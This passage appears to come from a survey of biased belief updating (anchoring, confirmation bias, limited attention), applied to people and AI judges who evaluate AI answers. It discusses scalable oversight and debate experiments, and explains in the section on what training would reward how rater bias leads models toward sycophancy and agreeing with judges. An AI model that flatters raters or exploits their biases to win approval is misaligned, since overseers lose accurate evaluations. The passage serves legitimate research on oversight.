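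Experts are also subject to anchoring. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a 2006 study by Englich and colleagues in which experienced legal professionals moved their sentencing decisions toward random numbers. In one experiment, the participants rolled two dice to get the number themselves. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) calls anchoring one of the most robust and widely replicated findings in research on human decisions.

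### An anchor that the sender supplies

The simplest model of anchoring changes one term in the formula for conservatism. With an anchor A, a weight χ on the anchor and a correct posterior ν, the receiver's belief is

D(ν) = χA + (1 − χ)ν

If A is her prior, this is conservatism. But an anchor can be any number, including one the sender supplies. In the wheel experiment, the two anchors were 55 points apart and the median estimates were 20 points apart, so a rough estimate of χ, the anchor's weight, is 20/55, or 0.36.

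Suppose the prosecutor mentions a figure of 80 percent before presenting any evidence, and a judge with χ = 0.25 anchors on it. The prior probability of guilt is still 0.3, and the judge still convicts when her belief reaches 0.5. The correct posterior she needs to convict, ν*, now solves 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75ν* = 0.5, so ν* is 0.4. The prosecutor wins 0.3/0.4, or 75 percent, of his cases, compared with 53 percent when the same judge's anchor is her own prior.

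| Anchor (χ = 0.25) | Correct posterior needed to convict | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 45 | 85 |
| 0.3 (her prior) | 0.567 | 53 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 75 | 55 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 90 | 40 |

The judge gives the evidence the same weight in every row, so whether underreacting to it protects or harms her depends on the anchor. Underreacting protects her when the anchor is below her threshold for conviction and harms her when the anchor is above it.

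A conservative receiver was guaranteed to do no worse than with silence because she started from the prior, where acquitting was the right choice. A judge who starts from 0.8 would convict before updating. When the evidence justifies a belief of 0.4, she stops short of it, still above the threshold, and convicts when she should acquit.

If χ is large enough, the prosecutor needs no evidence. When χ is 0.4, an anchor of 0.8 alone raises the judge's belief from 0.3 to 0.5. If χ were 0.36 for beliefs about guilt, as it was for the estimates in the wheel experiment, an anchor of 0.9 would be enough.

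The formula probably overstates the effect of extreme anchors, because it assumes that a more extreme anchor always pulls harder. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes the pull as especially strong when the anchor is plausible. A prosecutor who opened with 100 percent might gain less than the last row suggests.

### Releasing evidence in steps

Anchors usually come before the evidence, which raises the broader question of whether a sender can gain by choosing when the receiver learns things. He can't if the receiver is Bayesian, because she multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio of each message, and the product is the same whether the messages come together or one at a time.

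Kobayashi studies a sender who can release evidence in two steps to a receiver who follows the Grether rule. The receiver's belief after the first message becomes her prior for the second. If she underweights her prior, she does so twice, and the second time she also discounts what she learned from the first message.

The judge with a = 0.5 and b = 1 convicts 76 percent of defendants if the prosecutor presents everything at once. She takes the square root of her prior odds, which raises them from 0.43 to 0.65, so the prosecutor can accuse an innocent defendant with probability 0.65.

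Now suppose he first sends an empty message, which raises her odds to 0.65. When the real evidence arrives, she takes the square root again and starts from 0.81. He can then accuse an innocent defendant with probability 0.81, which gives him about 87 convictions. With four empty messages before the evidence, he would get 98. Kobayashi notes that the conviction rate approaches 100 percent from any prior as the number of steps grows, and suggests that such an extreme result may be a reason to limit the number of steps or choose a different updating rule.

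The opposite bias need not hurt the prosecutor. With a = 2, an empty first message would hurt him because the judge would square her odds of 0.43, lowering them before he had presented any evidence. He can avoid this by presenting all his evidence in the first step. An accusation then brings her odds to exactly even (1:1), and squaring them in the second step leaves them unchanged.

| Weight on prior odds (b = 1) | Convictions per 100, one step | Two steps, first one empty | Two steps, best plan |
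|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 76 | 87 | 87 |
| a = 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| a = 2 | 43 | 32 | 43 |

Kobayashi proves that the pattern holds for every b. In the prosecutor's problem, two steps help when a is below 1 and make no difference when a is 1 or more.

Updating with a = 1 is divisible, meaning that the receiver reaches the same belief whether she processes two messages together or one after the other. Each message multiplies her odds by its likelihood ratio raised to the power b, so she may overreact or underreact to every message and still reach the same belief in either case. Kobayashi's main theorem covers rules under which conclusive evidence leads to the same belief from any prior. For these rules, under mild technical conditions, timing is irrelevant to every sender in every problem if and only if the rule is divisible. The one-step method of the previous section therefore remains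 valid for a divisible receiver when evidence arrives over time.

### When the order of the evidence matters

A receiver whose updating isn't divisible may also reach different conclusions from the same evidence in a different order. Suppose her prior probability that the defendant is guilty is 0.5 and she receives two messages, one four times as likely if he is guilty and the other four times as likely if he is innocent. The messages cancel, so the correct posterior is 0.5. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, she ends at 0.33 if the evidence of guilt comes first and at 0.67 if it comes last. With a = 2 and b = 1, she ends at 0.8 if it comes first and at 0.2 if it comes last. Underweighting the prior therefore gives the latest message more influence, while overweighting it anchors her to the first.

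Conservatism produces a weaker version of the first pattern. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* gives an example with a prior of 0.5, χ = 0.5 and two messages that are each right 75 percent of the time. When the messages conflict, the receiver's belief ends at 0.49 or 0.51, depending on which came last.

Although the order effect is small here, a sender can gain a good deal by presenting more rounds of evidence to a conservative receiver. In another example, the prior probability of guilt is 0.25 and χ is 0.5. With one round of evidence, the prosecutor can convict a third of defendants. The other two-thirds are certainly innocent, but the judge still puts the chance of guilt at 0.125 for each of them. The prosecutor can therefore keep ordering tests that occasionally give a false positive until some innocent defendants pass the conviction threshold of 0.5, and this further testing doesn't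 undo the convictions he already has. But his conviction rate can't exceed 62.5 percent. When a defendant is innocent, the judge's belief in guilt cannot rise on average, so it can reach 0.5 in at most half of those cases. Azrieli and Das prove that extra rounds help in every problem where a conservative receiver has two actions, initially prefers the one the sender dislikes, and could change her mind without being certain.

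A sender can also gain by repeating only the news he likes. Suppose he wants the receiver to have a high belief in some state. Her prior is 0.5 and χ is 0.5. Any single round of evidence leaves her average belief at 0.5. If he reveals the truth and then repeats it only when it is favorable, she ends at 0.25 after bad news and 0.875 after good news, for an average of 0.56. More repetition raises the average toward 0.625, and a more elaborate plan reaches 0.635.

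Repetition may help the receiver too. In the previous section, a judge with a prior of 0.3 and χ = 0.8 acquitted everyone, because even proof of guilt raised her belief only to 0.44. Presenting the same proof again would raise it to 0.55, and she would convict.

These results depend on how a belief carries over from one message to the next. If the receiver reasoned correctly throughout and distorted only her final belief, timing would make no difference. Azrieli and Das cite an experiment by Sarnoff in which, for a large fraction of subjects, the previous belief did not contain everything that influenced the next one. Their results also assume that enough repetition eventually convinces the receiver, which would not be true if every message pulled her belief toward the same fixed anchor. With an anchor of 0.8 and χ = 0.25, two empty messages would move the judge's belief from 0.3 to 0.43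 and then to 0.52, so she would convict every defendant without evidence.

### Raters who see an AI's answer

An AI's answer can act as an anchor for the people reviewing it. Researchers measure its influence by the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from her initial estimate toward the advice, divided by the distance between the estimate and the advice. If she first says 20, the AI says 40 and she settles on 30, the weight is 0.5. This is the anchor formula with her initial estimate in place of the correct posterior.

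The AI's answer usually contains information, unlike the number on a spun wheel, so evaluators can be right to give it some weight. Someone with two independent and equally good estimates should average them. The error is giving the AI's answer more weight than its accuracy justifies.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task while seeing an AI's estimates. Their final estimates reflected a weight of 0.55 on their own earlier estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. The AI's weight was 0.48 when experts had only ten seconds per image and 0.41 without the time limit.

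The AI's estimates reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often experts changed their answer to agree with the AI on whether a sample exceeded 25 percent tumor cells, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. Of 560 AI-aided judgments, 29 changed from wrong to right in this way, but 38, or 7 percent, changed from right to wrong. The AI influenced experts less when its estimate was poor, but it still influenced them.

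The AI round always came second, and no group repeated the task without the AI. Some of the 38 reversals might have happened without the AI, since people often give a different estimate when they see the same image again. The weight of 0.44 may also be too high, because a second attempt that came closer to the truth would tend to come closer to an accurate AI estimate even if the expert had ignored the AI.

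Schroeder and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing separate groups of people. In a preregistered experiment, 410 annotators labeled quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people labeled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Among annotators who saw no suggestions, majorities chose 40 percent of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. Among those who could see GPT-4's labels, the figure was between 81 and 87 percent in all three formats tested: a list of suggested labels, the same list with a note that it came from an AI, and labels already highlighted on the form.

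Highlighted labels had a larger effect on unanimity. All five annotators agreed with 38 percent of GPT-4's labels when the form highlighted them, compared with 8 percent when they saw no suggestions. Simple carelessness doesn't seem to explain the shift, because suggestions did not make annotators faster, and Schroeder and colleagues found no significant change in how often annotators failed comprehension questions.

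Labels like these are partly a matter of interpretation, so the experiment cannot show how many of the changes were errors, but it does show how an anchor can distort an evaluation. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the human labels with F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missing and unwarranted labels. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against those of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. One label, for people who based vaccine decisions on data, went from 4 quotes to 19.

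Paying for accuracy may not help much here either. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for emissions figures taken from company reports, and a bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. People accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged, which suggests that some agreement in such tasks comes from avoiding work rather than from a change of belief. Participants skeptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favored automation.

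### Which answer comes first

In a pairwise comparison, the first answer a rater reads may affect how she judges the second. There is little evidence of this effect in people. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that, in randomly ordered comparisons, people preferred the second answer almost exactly half the time. This is only weak evidence that order had no effect on them, because shuffling the answers after they had chosen would produce the same figure. All three AI judges in the study favored the second answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60 percent of the time.

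Random ordering makes this kind of bias much less harmful. Suppose a judge picks the second answer regardless of quality in one comparison out of five, and otherwise picks the better answer 90 percent of the time. She will choose the second answer in 60 percent of comparisons. Since the better answer comes second half the time, it wins 82 percent of comparisons, the same share as with the raters who were tired one time in five. Random ordering turns the systematic error into a random one, which more comparisons can overcome. It doesn't help when an AI suggestion pulls every rater toward the same label.

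One way to limit that pull is to hide the AI's answer until the rater has recorded her own. The annotation project *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did this to keep its human judgments independent, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes it for accountants, who would also record their evidence and confidence. The independent judgments are useful in themselves, but asking for them first may not improve the final decision. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people typically moved only about 30 percent of the way toward outside advice. At that rate, someone who first says 60 would settle on 54 if the AI correctly answers 40. The accounting proposal leaves open whether recording an estimate first reduces harmful reliance on the AI or strengthens the person's attachment to a wrong first guess.

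## Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favor what one already believes. Someone attached to a wrong first guess may not only give new evidence too little weight but also read it as support for the guess.

A receiver with confirmation bias can become more confident in her belief after seeing evidence against it. This differs from the biases in the last two sections. A conservative receiver updates in the right direction but too little, and a receiver with an anchoring bias is pulled toward a fixed value regardless of the evidence.

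Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and to pay too little attention to contrary evidence. Unlike confirmation bias, it concerns only beliefs that come from a machine, but the two can combine. An evaluator may accept an AI's answer because it came from an AI, then read whatever she finds next as confirming it.

*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) distinguishes confirmation bias from anchoring, which psychologists have not always done. It describes a 1964 experiment by Bruner and Potter in which about 90 people watched blurred pictures come slowly into focus. Everyone saw the same final image, but over half of those who started with a slight blur identified the pictures, compared with less than a quarter of those who started with a severe one. Rabin and Schrag call this anchoring because the second group could have simply stopped paying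 attention to new information once they had a guess, which can be sensible if paying attention takes effort.

Confirmation bias involves misreading evidence as support for an existing belief, which a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper seems to show. They gave the same research on whether the death penalty deters crime to 24 students who supported it and 24 who opposed it. Afterward, the supporters said they were more in favor than before, and the opponents said they were more against. Plous found the same pattern in 1991 after giving supporters and opponents of nuclear technology the same material on nuclear accidents and false alarms. Of the supporters, 54 percent became more favorable and 7 percent less. Of the opponents, 45 percent became more opposed and 7 percent less. If people had simply ignored the material, neither group's views would have changed. However, the students in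 the 1979 experiment were rating their own change of mind, and Rabin and Schrag cite a later study with more mixed results.

### Misreading contrary signals

Rabin and Schrag model this with a single error. A person starts out thinking that two hypotheses are equally likely. She then receives independent signals, each with the same probability, above one-half, of pointing to the true hypothesis. Once she favors a hypothesis, she misreads each signal against it as a signal for it with probability q, but she always reads supporting signals correctly. She doesn't know she misreads signals, and she applies Bayes' rule correctly to the signals as she sees them.

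Suppose signals are right 70 percent of the time, and an early misleading one has led an evaluator to favor the false hypothesis. Of the next 100 signals, about 70 will contradict her belief and 30 will support it. If she misreads half of the contradicting signals as support (q = 0.5), she counts 65 signals for her belief and 35 against. More evidence therefore tends to make her surer of the false hypothesis.

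The tipping point is 2 in 7. If she misreads 20 of the 70 contrary signals, she counts 50 on each side. Above that rate, the evidence as she sees it favors the false belief. In general, if signals are right with probability θ, the tipping point is

q = 1 − 1/(2θ)

This is 1 in 6 for signals that are right 60 percent of the time and 4 in 9 for signals that are right 90 percent of the time, so a mild bias is enough to overwhelm weak evidence.

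She may never reach this position, since the first signal will probably be right and her bias will then help her keep a true belief. The last column of the table gives the chance that someone who starts with no opinion and receives unlimited signals ends up almost certain of the false hypothesis.

| Contrary signals misread (q) | Share of signals that seem to support a false belief | Chance of ending certain of the false hypothesis |
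|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 44% | 0 |
| 2/7 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 58% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 19% |
| 0.8 | 86% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 30% |

In the last row, she never changes her mind after the first signal, which is wrong 30 percent of the time. Enough evidence always corrects her below the tipping point, but above it she may stay wrong however much evidence she sees.

Her confidence is also hard to interpret. Suppose q is 0.5 and she sees three signals for hypothesis A, followed by two for hypothesis B. She counts this as a net of one signal for A and puts the probability of A at 70 percent. An observer who knew about her bias would put it at 42 percent, because the second and third signals for A may have been misreadings, but the two for B must be genuine, since she was leaning toward A when she saw them. If the two signals for B had come first, she would still say 70 percent, but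 the observer would say 81 percent.

Rabin and Schrag prove that overconfidence is the usual result. A person has probably held her current view for most of the time she was gathering evidence, so she has probably misread some of the evidence against it. Someone who changed her mind recently is likely to be underconfident. The observer sometimes favors the opposite hypothesis, but only when the evidence looks mixed, so the person's best guess is still right most of the time.

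People can also be conservative, meaning they update their beliefs too little in response to new evidence. *How much do we learn?* (Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues, 2025) adds conservatism to Rabin and Schrag's model and shows how to distinguish it from confirmation bias using people's choices.

### Why there is no distortion function

A distortion function assigns one held belief to each correct posterior. Misreading doesn't fit this rule because it happens only some of the time. Suppose a judge thinks guilt is 60 percent likely, and a test that is right 70 percent of the time points to innocence. The correct posterior probability of guilt is 0.39. The judge holds that belief if she reads the result correctly, but believes 0.78 if she misreads it as pointing to guilt. As de Clippel and Zhang point out, the contrary result therefore leads to a probability distribution over two beliefs, which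 makes concavification hard to adapt.

They also offer a version of confirmation bias that does have a distortion function. It uses the anchor formula, with the anchor set at certainty in whichever state the prior favors. With a weight of 0.25 on that anchor, this judge would turn a correct probability of 0.39 into 0.54. The sender can plan around her as before, but her distortion no longer depends on chance.

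*Misinterpreted Persuasion* (Sun, 2024) keeps the chance element but solves the sender's problem differently. What the receiver should believe after one message depends on which other messages she might have mistaken for it, so the sender has to choose all the beliefs together instead of considering each separately, as concavification allows.

The result depends on which message counts as contrary. In the prosecutor's usual investigation, 60 of 100 defendants are accused, and 30 of those 60 are guilty. The judge's prior probability of guilt is 0.3, so by Rabin and Schrag's definition she favors innocence and would misread accusations as evidence of innocence. If she misreads one in five, she convicts 48 defendants, half of them guilty, and gets 70 verdicts right, the same number as an unbiased judge.

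Sun instead treats a message as confirming if it would leave the judge closer to her starting belief. An accusation would move her from 0.3 to 0.5 and a clearance would move her from 0.3 to 0, so the clearance counts as contrary. If she unknowingly misreads one clearance in five as an accusation, she convicts 68 defendants. The eight extra are all innocent, so her correct verdicts fall to 62, fewer than if she had acquitted everyone.

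Sun shows that this harm comes from not knowing about the misreading. A receiver who knows how often she misreads, and allows for it, does as well as one who never misreads.

### Checking an AI's answer

Evaluators often know an AI's answer before they start checking it, and they usually have reason to think the AI is competent. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check answers under these conditions. Their concern is scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

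The participants were 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who were each given 48 questions over several weeks. The questions had two possible answers each and covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. The participants first said how likely they thought each answer was. They then saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75 percent of the time, though they knew only that such answers were usually but not always right. They revised their probabilities, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI, and gave a final judgment. Half of them also received research guidance, a list of six questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check that particular answer.

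Participants who had the guidance got 73 percent of the questions right, and those without it got 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. In the first of two recruitment waves, the guided group did slightly but significantly worse, with 72 percent against 74, but that comparison was exploratory and the second wave showed no such difference. Neither group did better than it would have by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave.

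The guidance was not very good. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39 percent of its suggestions would lead a layperson toward the right answer. Among the suggestions it had marked as high priority, the figure was 55 percent. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the lists of suggestions may also have encouraged people to work through them mechanically.

More worryingly, doing research made people in both groups surer of GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Participants' accounts suggest this may be because many of them took a failure to find anything against the answer as a point in its favor. One wrote about a question GPT-4 had got wrong, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

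Someone who updates correctly by Bayes' rule will sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer, because sources can mislead. But the experiment measured confidence as the logarithm of the odds, and by that measure their confidence should fall or stay level on average across many cases in which the answer is wrong. The rise therefore suggests faulty reasoning, although 12 questions is a small sample.

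Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, but it could have happened without participants misreading anything. They may have overestimated how likely they were to find a flaw in an answer about surgery or Lojban in 20 minutes of searching, and so been too reassured when they found none. Everyone in the experiment saw GPT-4's answer before doing research, so there was no comparison group that did the same research without seeing it.

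The research did help somewhat. Participants moved less toward GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, with about a twofold difference in how much their odds changed. They picked up some signs of error, but not enough to move them away from wrong answers on average. The guidance reduced this difference, since people who had it moved toward wrong answers as much as the others did but moved less toward right answers.

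### Knowing the answer or deferring to the AI

In an earlier experiment with more encouraging results, Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people who talked with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts, which suggested that ordinary conversation might help people catch an AI's mistakes.

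Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts and found that on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. They were most accurate when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest.

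That strategy can be more accurate than either partner alone, even if neither catches a mistake. If a person knows the answers to 30 percent of the questions and the model is right on 70 percent of the rest, together they get 79 percent right. The gain comes entirely from things the person knows and the model doesn't, so it shrinks as models improve.

The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, and people would get more of those questions wrong however well they questioned the model. On the other test, about long stories that participants had no time to read in full, the number of messages made no difference. Recchia and colleagues think this is because hardly anyone could have known the answers beforehand.

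They also ran a preliminary experiment with questions that few laypeople could answer unaided. Each of 192 participants discussed four questions with a model that was right 75 percent of the time alone. Half of them had only the conversation and got 69 percent right, significantly less than the model alone. The other half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers and got 73 percent right, not significantly different from the model. The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), adds that reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, though it gave no advantage overall. Considering the opposite case is an established remedy for confirmation bias, so one would expect this pattern if the bias were part of the problem.

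Recchia and colleagues caution that their failures to find a benefit provide little evidence about whether people can supervise stronger AI systems in general. They tested two simple kinds of help on two-option questions, with non-expert evaluators. Experts might do better, as might people using more elaborate methods such as multi-round debate between AIs.

### Judges who already hold a view

Participants in these experiments probably had no strong opinion about Lojban or contract law until GPT-4 gave them one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) used COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. The study recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge whether specific claims were true. In each of 448 sessions, a participant answered, questioned an AI adviser (GPT-4o) instructed to argue for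 one side, and then answered again. The adviser argued for the truth about half the time.

| Judge's first answer | Adviser argues for | Sessions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Truth | 135 | 90% |
| Right | Falsehood | 140 | 49% |
| Wrong | Truth | 83 | 75% |
| Wrong | Falsehood | 90 | 19% |

Judges' first answers influenced their final ones. Judges ended up agreeing with the adviser in 86 percent of the sessions where it argued for their first answer, and in 60 percent of those where it argued against it. But they still changed their minds often, giving up a correct answer about half the time when the adviser argued for a false one. They were more likely to switch when the opposing argument was true. Overall accuracy still fell from 61.4 percent to 60.0 percent, because the adviser argued against a correct first answer in 140 sessions and against a wrong one in only 83.

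Judges did better when they heard two AIs argue opposite sides. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent over another 448 sessions, and the gain was about the same for mainstream and skeptical judges. Judges who started with a wrong answer were still less likely to correct it if they were confident. After a debate, 62 percent of the least confident switched to the right answer, compared with 33 percent of the most confident. Confirmation bias would produce this difference, but a Bayesian who starts out confident also needs more evidence to change her mind.

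*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on little-known scientific and technological developments, with 507 participants across five conditions. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Hearing both sides of a debate raised accuracy on specific questions from 41 to 58 percent, which is still not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Among people who heard a single AI adviser, accuracy went from 51 to 49 percent.

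Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges, instructing them to hold either a true or a false belief about the topic. After reading debates, some judges became polarized, much as the students had over the death penalty. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91 to 93 percent with the true belief and fell from 13 to 8 percent with the false one. GPT-5.2's accuracy with a false belief fell from 17 to 6 percent. Other models did not follow this pattern, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief improved from 4 to 20 percent. An instructed belief is an imperfect substitute for a conviction, because a model that sticks to it may only be following the instruction.

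### What training would reward

If raters interpret evidence as supporting what they already think, training on their choices should reward answers that agree with them. Rabin and Schrag's model gives an idea of how large this effect is.

Suppose raters compare a correct answer with one that repeats a common misconception. Each rater leans slightly toward one answer, checks one source, which is right 70 percent of the time, and picks the answer it seems to support. If raters read their sources accurately, they pick the correct answer 70 percent of the time whichever way they lean. If they misread half of the sources that contradict their leaning, those who lean toward the correct answer pick it 85 percent of the time, and those who lean toward the misconception pick the correct answer only 35 percent of the time.

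When raters are evenly divided between the correct answer and a misconception, the correct answer still wins 60 percent of comparisons. But if more than 70 percent of them share the misconception, the wrong answer wins most comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it higher. Giving raters more time to check would help only up to a point, because even with unlimited sources, 51 percent of those who initially leaned toward the misconception would end up certain of it.

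The incentive is stronger when a prompt reveals what the rater thinks. If raters write their own prompts, those judging answers to a question that assumes the misconception will mostly believe it themselves. They will prefer the wrong answer 65 percent of the time, even if the population is evenly divided. A reward model that takes the prompt into account can then learn to score the misconception higher for people who hold it and the truth higher for everyone else. A language model trained on that reward would learn to tell people what they already believe, which is called sycophancy.

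Unlike confirmation bias, automation bias (the tendency to trust machines) doesn't obviously favor either answer when a rater compares two, because both come from an AI. It matters more when the rater judges a single answer or has already seen an AI's verdict on the two.

The sessions with a single adviser show roughly how much an adviser gains by agreeing with the judge, if success means that the judge ends up on the adviser's side. When a judge's first answer was wrong, the adviser succeeded 81 percent of the time by agreeing with her and 75 percent of the time by arguing for the truth. With fewer than 100 sessions of each kind, that gap could be chance. When her first answer was right, the adviser succeeded 90 percent of the time by agreeing and 51 percent of the time by arguing for the falsehood. Agreeing therefore had a large advantage when the judge was right, but little or no advantage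 when she was wrong. These judges spent about 11 minutes on each claim and could question an adviser that cited its sources. A rater who compares two answers quickly has less opportunity to discover that her first answer was wrong.

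## Limited attention

Limited attention means judging from part of the available information because examining the rest takes time and effort. For example, a rater in a hurry may judge a long answer by its opening paragraph and general appearance.

Raters who lack evidence or make random slips can produce ratings similar to those of raters who skim. Someone who judges an AI agent by its final report, for example, may have no record of what the agent did. More time would help a rater who skims, but it wouldn't supply that record. Using more raters would average out random slips, such as clicking the wrong button, but not the errors of people who all skim in the same way.

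### Deciding how much to read

Economists call a receiver rationally inattentive if she weighs the effort of examining information against how much it would improve her decisions. Jain and Whitmeyer (2019), in *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, illustrate this with doctors, who would need about 600 hours to skim one month's new research relevant to general practice. Doctors may read only the nontechnical parts of a paper, or just its title, and drug companies can design their pamphlets with this in mind.

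In the basic model, the sender sets an upper limit on what the receiver can learn, and she may choose to learn less. She updates correctly on whatever she takes in. A common assumption is that effort grows with the square of how far her belief moves:

cost of attention = c × average of (posterior − prior)²

Suppose the judge from earlier sections must make this effort to read a report, and values a correct verdict at 1 and a wrong one at 0. The prosecutor's original investigation no longer works. It led to 70 correct verdicts in 100, the same number as acquitting everyone, so reading the report doesn't benefit her. Even if the effort is tiny, she ignores the report and acquits.

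The prosecutor therefore has to make his report worth reading. When c is 0.5, he does best by accusing 21 innocent people instead of 30, which makes 59 percent of his accusations correct. The table shows his best result for each value of c. The last column shows how well the judge would do if he made all the facts available and she chose how much to examine.

| Cost of attention (c) | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts if all facts are available |
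|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 56 | 74 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 79 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 45 | 85 | 100 |
| 1 | 37 | 85 | 100 |
| 2 | 11 | 74 | 75 |
| 2.5 or more | 0 | 70 | 70 |

A moderate cost of attention helps this judge, much as conservatism did. At c = 0.75 she gets 15 more verdicts right than she would without any evidence, though the effort offsets the equivalent of about 8 of them. At higher values of c she learns too little to be sure that the people she acquits are innocent, and if c is high enough, she stops reading.

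*Persuasion under costly learning* (Wei, 2021) studies a sender trying to persuade a receiver for whom paying attention takes effort. The dissertation *Essays in Dynamic Games and Information Economics* summarizes the results for a seller and a buyer. The seller still distorts information, but less than he would if attention took no effort. He always does worse with a less attentive buyer, while the buyer can learn either more or less as paying attention takes more effort.

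Competition can remove the distortion. Jain and Whitmeyer study two sellers who each want the buyer to choose them. If attention takes enough effort, she wants to learn about only one of them. A seller who held something back would gain nothing, because she could learn about his rival instead. In equilibrium, both can provide as much information as she would want.

A rationally inattentive receiver seems to make mistakes to someone who ignores the cost of attention. In the 2020 working paper, de Clippel and Zhang say that her updating has a distortion function if the cost is posterior-separable, meaning that each posterior has its own cost and the total is their weighted average. The formula above meets this condition, but the judge example shows that their statement needs a qualification. When c is 0.5, a report that proves innocence lowers the judge's belief to 0 if the investigation is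 worth reading. The same finding from the prosecutor's original investigation leaves her belief at 0.3, because she doesn't read it. No fixed map from correct posteriors to held beliefs covers both cases.

The prosecutor can still account for the judge's limited attention when he designs his report. He could give her directly whatever she would learn from a longer report, so he needs to consider only reports that she would read in full. After reading such a report, she holds the correct posterior.

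### When a well-meaning sender withholds detail

A sender who wants a receiver with limited attention to decide well can sometimes help her by leaving something out. When there are several issues to learn about, she may neglect one that matters, and withholding information about another can redirect her attention. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) prove in *Attention Management* that full information is always best only when there is a single issue. With only two states, for example, full information is best because the receiver can use it only to tell one state from the other.

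Their follow-up, *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), gives the example of a teacher preparing a student for an exam. The exam contains 100 true statements, 100 false ones and 100 whose truth is uncertain. The student marks each statement with a number from −1 for false to 1 for true, with 0 for uncertain, and loses the square of her error. Her effort lowers her payoff by 0.6 times the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities she gives to true, false and uncertain.

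If the teacher gives her all the answers, she doesn't find it worth the effort to learn which statements are uncertain. Telling true from uncertain takes as much effort as telling true from false, but changes her mark by only 1 instead of 2. She therefore sorts the statements into two groups, with the uncertain ones split between them, and marks one group 2/3 and the other −2/3. Her average loss is 0.22.

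Now suppose the teacher lists seven of the true statements and seven of the false ones as uncertain. This makes the uncertain list slightly less distinct from the others, so the student needs less effort to tell the three lists apart. Her marks for them still differ by 1, so she now finds it worthwhile to learn all three. She marks the 14 misplaced statements wrongly and the other 286 correctly, and her average loss falls to 0.05. When attention takes more effort, the teacher does better to exaggerate by presenting uncertain statements as leaning true or false.

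In *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, Bloedel and Segal (2021) reach a related conclusion, but their receiver has to work to decipher the sender's message, while the student worked to learn the state. A well-meaning sender gives full detail when the decision is close and little is at stake, and groups the remaining cases under a broad recommendation. Putting a fairly good investment in the same category as an excellent one raises the average value of acting on the message, so the receiver reads it more carefully. In *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, Bloedel and Segal (2019) add that withholding detail doesn't help if the receiver has a fixed amount of attention, because the sender then can't get her to give more.

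A sender with different interests may instead give the reader more detail than she can attend to. In *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, Bloedel describes an online retailer that seeks revenue by distracting shoppers with detailed product information, who then buy more low-quality products. The amount of detail in a message is therefore a poor guide to the sender's motives, since a short answer may omit things to help the reader and a long, accurate one can still mislead her about what matters.

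### Judging by cues

Raters can save effort by judging an answer on features that are easy to notice. They can see in a second whether it is long, sounds confident, has headings or cites sources, but checking its claims might take half an hour. These features are often informative. A longer answer has room for more facts, for example, and people who know a subject often sound more confident than those who are guessing.

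*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that some of the link between length and reward is legitimate. It cites evidence that reward models give higher scores to longer answers when the extra words add information, and that the link flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A developer who removed every effect of length would therefore discard some information about quality.

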